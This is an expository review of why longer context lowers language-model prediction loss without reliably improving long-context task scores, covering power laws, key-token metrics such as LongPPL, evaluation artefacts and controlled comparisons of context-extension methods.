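# Why loss gains from longer context may not transfer to downstream task performance

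## How prediction loss falls as context grows

A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the pieces before it. Its predictions improve on average as it sees more of the preceding text, and the improvement is regular enough for a short formula to fit. Developers have built on that regularity and extended their models to inputs as long as a book or a code repository. But a model that predicts long text well may still answer questions about it badly, or miss a plain statement in the middle of it.

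### Tokens, loss and three kinds of length

A language model predicts text one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. Its *prediction loss* on a text is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual next token, averaged over all the tokens. Lower is better, and the unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural. Training consists largely of adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower this loss over a very large body of text.

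A model might give the four tokens "door was still locked" probabilities of 0.10, 0.50, 0.25 and 0.80, in that order. The negative natural logarithms are 2.303, 0.693, 1.386 and 0.223, and their mean, 1.151 nats, is the prediction loss. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the loss, here 3.16, which means the model is on average as uncertain as a choice among slightly more than three equally likely tokens. The two measures rank models identically on the same text. If the context also includes the previous chapter, in which somebody tries the same door, the probability of "door" might rise to 0.40. With the other three probabilities unchanged, the loss would fall to 0.805 nats and the perplexity to 2.24.

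"Context length" can refer to three quantities. The *training window* is the longest stretch of text a model receives in one training sequence. The *visible context* is the text a user gives the finished model as input. The third quantity, which is harder to observe, is how much of the visible context influences the output. Training on long sequences takes a lot of compute, so developers usually train on short windows first and then continue on longer ones in a stage called *context extension*. A *downstream task*, such as question answering, is scored on the model's answers rather than on its next-token predictions.

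### Two experiments behind one curve

One way to measure how loss changes with context length is to train several models with different training windows and compare them. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2023) did this in *LongNet* for windows from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, testing on inputs of mixed length over the same range. Longer windows gave lower loss, both in their own design and in an ordinary Transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained models of 20 million to 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of Project Gutenberg books, with seven windows from 512 to 32,768 tokens and the same token budget for each. On short test inputs, loss fell until the window reached about 8,192 tokens and then rose again. These findings are compatible because a long training window may lower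 loss on long inputs but raise it on short ones. Interpreting a curve from this kind of experiment therefore requires knowing the length of the test inputs.

In the other experiment, the weights stay fixed and only the visible context varies. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) does this by hiding everything except the last *l* tokens before the one to predict, so the same targets are used at every length. Another method, which needs less compute, runs the model once over many long documents and records *loss by position*, such as the average loss on the tenth token or the thousandth. A token at position *n* has *n* − 1 tokens before it, so position stands in for the amount of visible context. The substitution is imperfect because the kind of text also changes with position. The tenth token of a book, for example, is often part of the title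 page.

The loss for a whole window is the mean of the losses at its positions, so it can fall as the window grows even if the model does not use distant text. Suppose a model uses only the last 1,000 tokens, and scores 3 nats on each of the first 1,000 tokens and 2 nats on every later one. Its average loss is 2.5 nats over 2,000 tokens, 2.1 over 10,000 and 2.01 over 100,000. The average falls only because the poorly predicted opening makes up a smaller share of the window. Showing that distant text helps requires measuring the loss at the far positions alone, or hiding the distant text and scoring the same targets again.

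### The power law and its diminishing returns

With well-trained finished models, Shi and colleagues find that loss on web text and on other corpora closely follows

L(l) = C₀ + C / l^γ

where *l* is the visible context. C₀ is a floor, the loss that remains however much text the model receives. C sets the size of the part that context can remove, and the exponent γ sets how fast it goes. Each doubling of *l* multiplies the removable part by 2^−γ. The table uses invented but plausible values: C₀ = 1.5, C = 16 and γ = 0.5.

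| Visible context (tokens) | Loss (nats) | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.000 | |
| 2,048 | 1.854 | 0.146 |
| 4,096 | 1.750 | 0.104 |
| 8,192 | 1.677 | 0.073 |
| 16,384 | 1.625 | 0.052 |
| 32,768 | 1.588 | 0.037 |

Each doubling of the context removes about 29 per cent of the loss remaining above the floor, so the gain in nats shrinks each time, while the number of added tokens doubles. A token added in the last step of the table therefore reduces the loss, on average, by one sixty-fourth as much as a token added in the first step. The first two doublings account for 0.25 nats of the total fall of 0.412 nats.

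In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) explain why an ideal predictor's loss never rises with more context when the text is stationary, meaning that its statistics are the same wherever one starts reading. The predictor can always ignore the extra token, so its loss at position *n* + 1 is no higher than at position *n*. How far the loss falls depends on the text. For a series of coin tosses, it does not fall at all. For a random string of zeros and ones in which two ones never appear in a row, one token of context gives the whole reduction. A real model's loss also includes modelling error on top of the unavoidable part, so it can rise as context grows.

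### Measurements from 2020 to 2026

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) plotted loss at each position in a 1,024-token window and found that it fell as a power of position. Larger models had lower loss at every position except the first. On the very earliest tokens, models trained with a window of only eight tokens beat the largest 1,024-token models. Kaplan and colleagues attributed this to capacity, because a model with a short window can devote all its weights to predicting the first few tokens. They also found that models learn short-range patterns before longer-range ones during training.

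*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) reported that loss falls as context grows, following a power law plus a constant, for language and for video frames. Images did not follow this pattern, since their loss was highest at the first pixels and near the centre. The law therefore depends on how the data are structured and is not a general property of autoregressive models.

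*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines a model's in-context learning score as its loss at the 500th token minus its loss at the 50th, and uses the score as a proxy for how well the model learns from its prompt. Because the score measures only the change in a model's own loss, a model can have lower loss than another at every position and still get a worse score, if the gap between them is larger at the 50th token than at the 500th. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) therefore reports within-model and between-model comparisons separately for models of 360 million to 3 billion parameters.

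*Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues at Meta, 2023) reported the measurements that did most to make context length look like a resource to scale. The team trained Llama 2 models on a further 400 billion tokens, in sequences of 16,384 or 32,768. Validation loss fell towards a floor, following a power law up to 32,768 tokens. For the model with 70 billion parameters, each doubling of context cut the loss above the floor by about 30 per cent, which corresponds to an exponent of roughly 0.5. The total loss fell by a much smaller percentage. Larger models had larger exponents and so gained more from each doubling. Scores on four question-answering and summarisation tasks also rose steadily as the prompt limit increased, so loss and ability appeared to improve together.

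Later work found different exponents. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch and obtained exponents of 0.325 on TinyStories, a collection of machine-written short stories, and 0.265 on Wikipedia articles. With these exponents, doubling the context removes 17 to 20 per cent of the removable loss. Several architectures gave nearly the same figures, which suggests that the exponent is a property of the text. However, the tests reach only a few tens of tokens, so the difference from Xiong's estimate may come from the range of context lengths as much as from the data.

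Cagnetta and colleagues also derive how far back a model can make use of earlier tokens. By their criterion, the correlation between two tokens at a given distance must be distinguishable from the sampling noise in the training data. On TinyStories, the amount of training text this requires grows as the distance to the power 1.76. A model would therefore need nearly sixty times as much training text to use tokens ten times as far back, even if its context window were already wide enough to include them.

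The newest curves extend much further and flatten out. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) breaks down loss by token position at context lengths of 32,000 and 128,000 for models with 3 billion parameters. Each curve comes from a separate model extended to that length, so the training window and the visible context changed together. The longer curve looks more like a stretched copy of the shorter one than a continuation of it. In *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026), which compares several designs after further training at 32,000 tokens, loss on books is flat or falls gently beyond the first 4,000 tokens, as the formula predicts far from its steep end.

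### Why distant text carries information

The curve would reach its floor quickly if text thousands of tokens back held nothing relevant to the next token. Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, measured how much it holds. Cut a passage of *L* tokens into two halves, X and Y. The *mutual information* between them is

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H(Y) is the lowest total loss that any predictor could reach on the second half without seeing the first, and H(Y|X) is the lowest it could reach after seeing the first. The difference, in nats, is how much the first half lowers the minimum loss. Chen and colleagues estimated this reduction using Llama 3.1 405B on Wikipedia and on books published before 1919. It grew as a power of length, L^β, across thousands of tokens. When they split the passages into unequal parts, the fitted exponents were between about 0.6 and 0.8, depending on the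 corpus and the method. They think these are underestimates, because even a very large model captures long-range dependence imperfectly.

When β is below 1, the total reduction in loss grows with passage length, but the reduction per token shrinks. With β = 0.7, doubling the passage multiplies the total by 1.62 and the reduction per token by 0.81. This is another form of the power law for loss. If the lowest achievable loss at position *n* is C₀ + C/n^γ and the text is stationary, the summed loss of the first half exceeds that of the second by an amount proportional to L^(1−γ), so β = 1 − γ. The exponents of Cagnetta and colleagues then imply β near 0.68 and 0.74, inside the range that Chen and colleagues measured on much longer passages.

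Correlations between single pairs of tokens are a poor substitute for this measure. If a text consists of one randomly chosen token repeated throughout, any two of its tokens share the same large amount of information, however far apart they are. But the last token of the first half predicts the second half as well as the whole first half does.

Chen and colleagues derive a condition on memory from the law. The state a model stores after reading the first half must hold the information that the first half shares with the second, so it has to grow at least as fast as L^β. Under *full attention*, the original Transformer design, each token can draw directly on every earlier token. The model meets the condition automatically because it keeps a set of vectors for each earlier token, so its state grows in proportion to *L*. *Sliding-window attention* lets each token draw directly only on a fixed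 number of recent tokens, so the state stops growing once that window is full. State-space models such as Mamba compress all earlier text into a state of fixed size, so they can meet the condition only if the model itself is made larger as the text gets longer.

Loss by position on 4,096-token book passages is consistent with this. A Transformer with 125 million parameters and a Mamba model with 130 million had similar loss at the start, but the Transformer had lower loss at later positions. A Transformer with 355 million parameters had higher loss than a Mamba model with 790 million at the start but matched it by the end. Chen and colleagues stress that the condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a model may store everything and still predict poorly.

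### From loss to tasks

The simplest check of whether a model can retrieve what it has read is a *needle test*, in which the model must find a fact or string hidden in long unrelated text. RULER, a 2024 benchmark, combines needle tests with other synthetic tasks, such as finding the most frequent words and answering questions among distracting passages, at any length the tester chooses. HELMET, also from 2024, focuses more on applications, including summarisation, answering from retrieved documents and learning from many solved examples in the prompt, at lengths up to about 128,000 tokens.

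A model with lower loss can still do much worse on a needle test. Tandon and colleagues built a Transformer with an 8,000-token sliding window that keeps training some of its weights on the input as it processes it. At a context length of 128,000 tokens, it had lower loss than full attention at every position, although most of its lead came from the earlier tokens. On RULER's easiest needle test, which requires finding a passkey hidden in the text, full attention succeeded 99 per cent of the time, the new design 6 per cent and a plain sliding-window model 7 per cent. An 8,000-token window covers 6.25 per cent of a 128,000-token input, so both windowed models found the passkey about as often as it happened to fall within the window. Tandon and colleagues explain that their method compresses the text and drops details that seem irrelevant, and the passkey is deliberately unrelated to the text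 around it.

*Which State Should Prediction Read?* reports a milder case in which lower loss did not bring better retrieval. One design's loss was about 0.04 nats lower than the ordinary Transformer's at all positions beyond 4,000 tokens, but it found passkeys less often at context lengths of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. The comparison used one training run per model.

These reversals need an explanation because the loss curve has been used to argue for longer windows, and research on it has mostly stopped at the loss. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (Montgomery et al., 2025) points out that earlier work fitted validation loss to context length without relating context length to downstream performance. The formula can forecast the average loss at 128,000 tokens fairly well, but it could not have predicted the passkey scores. This leaves open the question of which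 abilities reliably improve when average loss falls.

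## What an average over all tokens leaves out

Average loss gives every token the same weight, and most tokens in a long document are predictable from the few sentences before them. Suppose 1 per cent of the tokens in a text depend on something thousands of tokens earlier. A model that learns to use this distant text cuts its loss on those tokens from 4 nats to 1, which raises the typical probability of the right token from 0.02 to 0.37, but its average loss falls by only 0.03 nats. A second model ignores distant text, so its loss on those tokens stays at 4 nats. Its loss on the other 99 per cent falls by 0.04 nats, which lowers its average by 0.0396 nats. The second model ends up with the lower average, although only the first uses distant text.

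A *key token* is one that a model predicts much better when it can see distant text. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) counted key tokens in 32,000-token passages from US government reports, using Llama 3.1 8B as the reference model. They counted a token if its loss was below 2 nats with the whole passage visible and more than 2 nats higher with only a local chunk of about 4,000 tokens. Only 1.42 per cent of tokens qualified. On another 25.20 per cent, the model predicted the token well but did better with the local chunk alone. An improvement of 3 nats on every key token would lower the average loss by 0.043 nats. In *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, one design beat an ordinary Transformer by about that much on average loss but found passkeys less often.

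In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much recent text a model needs to predict a token. They took tokens that the model predicted correctly and confidently, cut the context to the last 32 tokens, and lengthened it step by step until the model again ranked the right token first, with a lead of at least 0.2 in probability. For 75 to 80 per cent of these tokens, the last 96 tokens were enough, even 6,000 to 7,000 tokens into government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters. The method excludes tokens that the model gets wrong with full context, some of which may depend on distant text in ways the model cannot use. The result also depends on the criterion, since many more tokens needed a large part of the input when the recent text had to closely reproduce the model's whole probability distribution.

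### Which tokens gain from distant text

Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) gave the first detailed answer in *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* They studied the Routing Transformer, a 490-million-parameter model that accepts 8,192 tokens. In its top two layers, a token can draw on earlier tokens with similar content, however far back they are. On books from Project Gutenberg, the model's perplexity over all tokens stopped improving beyond about 2,000 tokens of context.

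For some groups of tokens, perplexity kept falling as the context grew. The clearest case was tokens that had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens back, such as the name of a character who returns after a long absence. These made up about a tenth of the sample, and their perplexity fell steadily up to 8,000 tokens of context. When a word was split into several tokens, predictions of the later pieces improved up to about 5,000. Rare tokens gained very little. Their perplexity fell from about 1,200 to 1,180 at 5,000 tokens and then rose again. Novels and other continuous narratives benefited more than magazines and textbooks. The model had also learned to count chapters. In one book, Sun and colleagues changed the heading "Chapter IV" to "Chapter V" 2,300 tokens before the real Chapter V, and the loss on that later "V" rose by more than 10 nats.

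Shuffling all the words more than 2,000 tokens back lowered overall perplexity very slightly. The model seems to have used which words appeared there but, with a few exceptions, not what they meant together. When the researchers pasted an exact copy of the target passage into the earlier text, it helped the model greatly if it was within the last 512 tokens and not at all if it was more than 2,000 back. Current models are much better at copying. The full-attention model that Tandon and colleagues tested in 2025 found a passkey in 128,000 tokens almost every time.

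Three years later, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, repeated the analysis with three models of 6 to 7 billion parameters. They repeatedly doubled the visible context from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens on six books. Loss fell most on nouns and adjectives and least on function words and punctuation. It usually fell more on a word's first token than on later tokens, which a model can often guess from the first. In the 2021 result, by contrast, the later tokens showed the more lasting gain. The more often the added text contained the five-token phrase ending in the target token, the more that token's loss tended to fall, with rank correlations between 0.31 and 0.53.

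Each doubling of context length improved the prediction of 40 to 55 per cent of tokens and worsened that of 35 to 46 per cent. Hu and colleagues count changes of any size and conclude that a large share of tokens benefits from distant text, which seems to contradict the small shares reported above. When Yi-6B's context grew from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, 39.8 per cent of tokens improved, 35.4 per cent got worse, and average loss fell by 0.009 nats. The loss on many tokens shifts slightly, up for some and down for others, so a count of improvements does not show how many tokens depend on the added text.

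### Tokens at the start of a window

As the previous section showed, the average over a window can fall as the window grows even if the model ignores distant text. The size of this effect can depend on how researchers split test documents that are longer than the window. The method that needs the least computation is chunked evaluation, which divides the document into pieces as long as the window and scores each piece separately. The first tokens of each piece then have almost no context, even when the document contains plenty of earlier text. *Shortformer* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2020) calls this the *early token curse*. About 94 per cent of tokens have at least 64 tokens before them when the window is 1,024 tokens long, but only half do when it is 128.

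Suppose a model never uses more than the last 100 tokens. Its loss is 4 nats on a token with fewer than 100 tokens before it in the same chunk, and 2.5 nats on any other. On an 8,000-token document, its average loss is 2.65 nats if the document is split into chunks of 1,000 tokens and 2.575 nats if the chunks are 2,000 tokens.

A sliding window removes most of the effect. The window moves forward a few tokens at a time, and only the newly added tokens count towards the score, so each has a nearly full window before it. In the example, only the first 100 tokens of the document remain at a disadvantage, and the average is 2.519 nats at both window lengths. Evaluation is slower, however, because the model processes the same text repeatedly. With a window of 3,072 tokens and steps of one token, it took almost 300 times as long as with chunks.

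Press and colleagues trained the same Transformer with different windows on Wikipedia articles and evaluated each version both ways:

| Window (tokens) | Perplexity, chunked | Perplexity, sliding window |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 23.81 | 19.76 |
| 512 | 20.10 | 18.41 |
| 1,024 | 19.11 | 17.97 |
| 3,072 | 18.65 | 17.92 |

When the context window grows from 128 to 3,072 tokens, loss falls by 0.244 nats in the chunked evaluation but by only 0.098 with a sliding window, so 60 per cent of the apparent gain disappears. From 1,024 to 3,072 tokens, almost all of the gain disappears. The remaining difference of 0.05 in perplexity is well within the variation between training runs (standard deviation 0.24 for the longest window).

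Each row of the table is a different model, so the comparison mixes the effects of training and evaluation. *Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021) kept the weights fixed. Its method, ALiBi, weakens attention in proportion to distance, which allows a model to accept inputs longer than its training window. One model was trained with a 512-token window and then tested on inputs of up to 3,072 tokens. Its perplexity improved from 19.73 to 18.40 in chunked evaluation but worsened slightly, from 17.98 to 18.30, with a sliding window. The paper concluded that the improvement probably came from having fewer tokens predicted with little preceding context, and that the model might not be using anything beyond 512 tokens. Because ALiBi favours recent text, other methods might make more use of the extra length.

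*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) points out that early tokens matter less as windows grow. With a window of 128,000 tokens, they would add only about 0.001 nats to the average in the example above. But the disadvantage can extend well past the first hundred tokens. If loss follows the power law of the previous section with an exponent of 0.5, the average over a chunk is twice as far above the floor as the loss at the chunk's last position. Chunked evaluation then makes a real gain from a longer window look twice as large. The token studies described above avoid this problem because Sun and colleagues scored only tokens near the end of each input, and Hu and colleagues used a sliding window.

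### Confidence and correct answers

Log loss depends on the probability a model gives to the right token, while most tasks are scored only on whether the answer is right. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) examines how far the two measures can diverge.

A theorem about copying binary strings covers Transformers with most of the position encodings in common use. In such a model, changing one symbol in a very long input barely changes the output probabilities, as long as the last symbol stays the same. Suppose the model copies some string confidently at every length. Once the string is long enough, if one of its bits is flipped, the model will still output the original string. The copy then fails a task that requires an exact match, but only one token is wrong. If the loss on that token is 9 nats and the loss on every other token is zero,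 the average loss over a string of 10,000 bits is 0.0009 nats.

The theorem guarantees that such strings exist, but not that they are common. To test for the effect in practice, Veličković and colleagues prompted Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, to copy a row of 0s and a row of 0s ending in a 1. As the rows grew longer, the probability of copying the final 1 collapsed, while the average losses on the two rows moved closer together. The results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes tried to end the copy early.

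Log loss can rank models wrongly even when there is only one answer to score and no average to hide it in. Consider questions with two possible answers and a model that always gives its chosen answer the same probability *c*. If a share *a* of its answers is correct, its loss is

L = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

The table applies this formula to three invented models.

| Model | Accuracy | Probability of its chosen answer | Loss (nats) |
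|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 90% | 0.60 | 0.551 |
| Calibrated | 85% | 0.85 | 0.423 |
| Overconfident | 90% | 0.999 | 0.692 |

The calibrated model, whose confidence matches its accuracy, has the lowest loss but gives the most wrong answers. The hesitant model incurs a small loss on every correct answer. The overconfident model incurs a loss of 6.9 nats on each mistake, and at that level of confidence it would need 93.9 per cent accuracy to match the calibrated model's loss.

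Loss can also fall without any change in the answers. If the hesitant model raised its confidence from 0.60 to 0.85 and still chose the same answers, its loss would drop from 0.551 to 0.336 nats. Hu and colleagues found that longer inputs made their models' probability distributions sharper, including on tokens where the model's first choice was wrong. They suggest that this growing confidence explains part of the fall in loss, but they did not measure how much.

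Veličković and colleagues then checked how often choosing a model by its loss gives the wrong one in practice. They trained a small Transformer to tell whether a string of up to 16 bits contains an odd number of ones, and saved a version every 100 steps. On new strings of the same lengths, loss and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94 across the saved versions, so versions with lower loss were usually more accurate. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, so versions with higher loss tended to be more accurate. The most accurate version at that length had one of the highest losses and was among the most confident. The task is artificial, but the result shows that loss can track accuracy at the lengths a model trained on and still be misleading at longer ones.

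Sun and colleagues had found a milder mismatch on ordinary books. They gave two models a passage and six possible continuations of 128 tokens each, and counted an answer as correct if the true continuation had the lowest perplexity. The Routing Transformer predicted individual tokens better than a variant limited to local attention, with a perplexity of 33.2 against 38.3 on the test books. But the two models were about equally bad at picking the true continuation, and showing them more than 2,000 tokens of the passage did not help.

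### LongPPL

If key tokens are lost in the average, one remedy is to average over them alone. In *What Is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025) first tested this on LongEval, a task where the important tokens are known. The model reads a long list of labelled lines, each containing a number, and must report the number on one of them. A standard reply mostly repeats the question and then gives the number. As the list grew from about 2,000 to 28,000 tokens, the accuracy of Yi-6B fell from 100 to 48 per cent. Its perplexity on the number rose from 1.49 to 2.08, while its perplexity on the other words rose only from 2.15 to 2.24. A second model showed the same pattern.

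Ordinary text has no marked answers, so Fang and colleagues use a strong model, the evaluator, to find the key tokens. For each token in a long document, they compute the evaluator's log probability twice, once with all the earlier text visible and once with only about the last 4,096 tokens. The difference is the token's gain from distant text:

gain(xᵢ) = log P₀(xᵢ | all earlier tokens) − log P₀(xᵢ | recent tokens only)

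A token counts as key if it passes two thresholds, both based on the evaluator's probabilities, P₀. Its gain must exceed 2 nats, so distant text must make it at least 7.4 times as probable. Its log probability with all the text visible must also be above −2, a probability of at least 0.135. A name that goes from 0.02 to 0.60 passes both. A common word that goes from 0.70 to 0.72 fails on gain, and a number that goes from 0.001 to 0.05 has a large gain but fails on probability. On LongEval, gain alone separated answer tokens from other tokens with 85.6 per cent accuracy, and the two measures together did so with 98.2 per cent.

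The model under test then reads the same documents in full, and only its loss on the key tokens counts:

LongPPL = exp( −(1/|K|) Σ log P(xᵢ | all earlier tokens) ), summed over the tokens xᵢ in K

K is the set of key tokens, and P denotes the tested model's probabilities. In the example that opened this section, LongPPL would be 2.7 for the model that uses distant text and 54.6 for the one that ignores it.

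Fang and colleagues computed LongPPL for nine models on 50 government reports. Models with lower LongPPL tended to score higher on LongBench, a collection of question-answering, summarisation and other tasks, with a correlation of −0.96. The correlations with LongEval and RULER scores were −0.86 and −0.84. Ordinary perplexity on the same reports had no clear relation to scores on any of the three benchmarks, and *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) likewise found that training loss was a poor guide to long-context ability. Repeated phrases do not explain LongPPL's correlations, because perplexity restricted to phrases that had already occurred in the text had a correlation of only −0.41 with LongBench and almost none with the other two benchmarks. Fang and colleagues also developed a training loss that gives extra weight to tokens that distant text makes easier to predict.

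LongPPL also changes predictably with model size and training. Qiao and colleagues measured it in 109 training configurations, with models of 31 million to 821 million parameters. Its logarithm fitted a sum of three power laws, one each for model size, training on short text and training on long text. A formula fitted to smaller models predicted the results of larger ones with an average error below 2 per cent. The formula cannot hold indefinitely because its constant term is negative, so with enough scale and training it would predict a negative logarithm, which is impossible for a perplexity.

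### What LongPPL depends on

The correlation of −0.96 is strong, but it comes from only nine models and text from one kind of document. The result also depends on how the key tokens are chosen. Without the probability threshold, the correlations with the three benchmarks shrank to between −0.34 and 0.11. With a gain threshold of 1 nat instead of 2, the correlation with RULER weakened from −0.84 to −0.69.

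The choice of evaluator matters most. When each model selected its own key tokens, eight of the nine had a LongPPL between 1.64 and 1.75, too close to distinguish them, because each was tested only on tokens it already predicted well. A separate evaluator avoids this but influences the ranking. With Qwen2-72B as evaluator, Mistral-7B had a better LongPPL than Qwen2-7B, at 2.68 against 2.99. With Mistral Large 2, the order reversed, at 3.49 for Mistral-7B and 2.73 for Qwen2-7B. The correlation with LongBench was −0.79 with Mistral Large 2 and −0.96 with both Qwen2-72B and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, so an evaluator does not have to be very large.

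The evaluator also limits what LongPPL can detect. If a token follows from distant text only by an inference that the evaluator cannot make, the token shows no gain and the test excludes it. The test also excludes a token if the relevant text is only 1,000 tokens back, because the evaluator sees that text in both conditions. LongPPL is therefore of little use on short texts. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) applied versions with much shorter cut-offs to written-out reasoning and found correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

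Key tokens are so few that the score can be unstable. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) used Qwen3-8B as evaluator on 50 government reports of up to 32,768 tokens and found 3,920 key tokens, about 80 per report, though one report had none. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) skips texts with fewer than ten key tokens because their scores are sometimes extremely large. Models also split text into tokens differently, so *Learning Length-Extrapolatable Recurrent Models* (2026) uses a fixed version of Qwen2-72B to mark the key passages in advance and counts a tested model's token only if it lies entirely within one of them. All models then get the same test, but the test still depends on the evaluator.

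Veličković and colleagues note that LongPPL averages over far fewer tokens and may therefore avoid the dilution in their copying example. But LongPPL is still a log loss, and they see a problem in log loss itself that no choice of tokens removes. Suppose the answer to a question is a five-digit number from early in a document, and all five digits are key tokens. One model gives each correct digit a probability of 0.80. Another gives four of them 0.99 and the fifth 0.40, with the remaining 0.60 on a wrong digit. The second model has the lower average loss, 0.191 nats per digit against 0.223. But if both models always output the most probable digit, only the first gets the number right.

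## Whether lower loss predicts better long-context scores

Studies that compare loss with long-context scores across models have reached opposite conclusions, largely because they varied different things. Two models may differ in architecture, training data, or the method used to extend their context window, or only in how long they were trained. Each difference can change average loss and task scores by very different amounts.

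### Comparisons from 2023 to 2025

By 2023, developers had many methods for extending the context window of a trained model, and they often judged the result by perplexity alone. Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2023) questioned this practice in *Giraffe*, because a model can reach a reasonable perplexity on ordinary text while attending only to, say, the last 512 tokens. A method that hid everything beyond the original window would therefore look successful, even though the model could not find a fact in the hidden part. Pal and colleagues tested several methods on a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, using questions with checkable answers. For one set of questions, they took Wikipedia articles that contained a numerical answer and changed the number wherever it occurred, so that the model could not answer from information stored in its weights. All the methods lost accuracy at lengths where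 perplexity was still reasonable.

In *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared three released models with context windows of at least 100,000 tokens. They measured loss on 50 books in pieces of 76,000 tokens. They also tested the models on summarising meetings, answering questions about stories, and finding one cat's name in a list of 3,200 owners and their cats.

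| Model | Loss (nats) | Meeting summaries (ROUGE-L) | Story questions (F1) | Cat names found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaRN 7B | 1.878 | 19.79 | 16.84 | 6.5% |
| LongLoRA 7B | 2.002 | 21.53 | 18.38 | 48.5% |
| Yi 6B | 2.069 | 20.48 | 14.49 | 38% |

The model with the lowest loss was by far the worst at retrieval. Llama 2, which was given at most the previous 4,000 tokens, had a lower loss (1.935) than two of the three long-window models. Hu and colleagues concluded that perplexity does not correlate with understanding of long text and may reflect only how well a model handles nearby text.

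Three models are too few to establish that a correlation is absent. Yi also splits text into tokens differently from the other two, so its loss per token is not comparable with theirs. YaRN and LongLoRA make a fairer comparison because both extend Llama 2. YaRN's loss was 0.124 nats lower, but it scored worse on every task. The two also differed in training data and extension method, and the result cannot show which difference explains why the model with lower loss scored worse.

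In *A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs*, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2024) removed most of these differences. They started every model from the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 checkpoint. For methods that need further training, they used the same billion-token dataset and one standard recipe. Most of the models had a target window of 32,000 tokens. "Exact" methods keep full attention and change only how the model encodes positions, while "approximate" methods restrict or summarise the context a token can attend to. The perplexities below are for books, at an input length of 32,000 tokens.

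| Variant | Attention | Perplexity | Needle test | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTK-32K | exact | 5.79 | 83.7 | 59.4 |
| CLEX | exact | 5.82 | 71.1 | 52.2 |
| NTK-64K | exact | 5.93 | 69.1 | 60.0 |
| YaRN | exact | 5.93 | 46.7 | 37.0 |
| Position interpolation | exact | 5.95 | 42.1 | 57.7 |
| Self-Extend | approximate | 6.11 | 25.8 | 29.5 |
| LM-Infinite | approximate | 6.71 | 23.9 | 12.3 |
| Landmark | approximate | 8.13 | 50.9 | 13.6 |
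| LongLoRA | approximate | 9.89 | 20.3 | 3.5 |
| NTK-Frozen | exact, no further training | 14.52 | 18.8 | 0.7 |

Lu and colleagues found a general correlation between perplexity and task scores, and suggested that earlier studies had missed it because their comparisons were uncontrolled and their data noisy. The table supports them only in part, because perplexity separates the failed extensions from the working ones but does not predict how the working ones rank on RULER. The five variants with the lowest perplexity also have the five highest RULER scores, and the rank correlation across all ten is −0.88. Among those five, however, it is only −0.10. Their losses span just 0.027 nats, while their RULER scores range from 37 to 60. YaRN and position interpolation have almost the same perplexity but differ by 21 points on RULER.

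Perplexity was also a less reliable predictor across designs. Landmark divides the input into blocks and picks out the most relevant ones. It had a much higher perplexity than YaRN or position interpolation but did better than both on the needle test. LM-Infinite, which keeps only the first few tokens and a window of recent ones, had a lower perplexity than Landmark but found less than half as many needles.

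LongLoRA did best on all the tasks in Hu's comparison and came near the bottom in Lu's. Lu and colleagues suggest that LongLoRA is sensitive to the training procedure, and they acknowledge that a single recipe may favour some methods over others. Each study measured particular trained models, so neither can settle how good a method is in general.

A developer often needs only to choose between training mixtures for a single model. In *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) reported that neither perplexity nor simple needle tests were a robust guide to this choice. They instead trained a copy of Llama 3 8B on 5 billion tokens of each candidate mixture, in sequences of 64,000 tokens. They then fine-tuned each model on instructions and compared scores on six groups of HELMET tasks, at lengths of 32,000 and 64,000 tokens.

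The better source of long documents depended on the task, which a single number would have hidden. When the long documents were code repositories, the model retrieved 99.2 per cent of values from a list of keys but scored only 61.2 on learning to classify from examples in the prompt. With books, it scored 94.9 on retrieval and 72.2 on classification. An equal mix of code repositories and books gave the best average. The best proportion was 60 per cent long text and 40 per cent short text.

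The results also depended on whether Gao and colleagues tested the models before or after instruction fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, scores on retrieval and on question answering over retrieved documents rose with the share of long text in the training data, but after fine-tuning they fell sharply at high shares. Gao and colleagues suspect that a model trained only on long text is a poor starting point for general fine-tuning. Developers usually measure loss before fine-tuning, which is too early to detect such a reversal.

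### Lower loss with almost no distant recall

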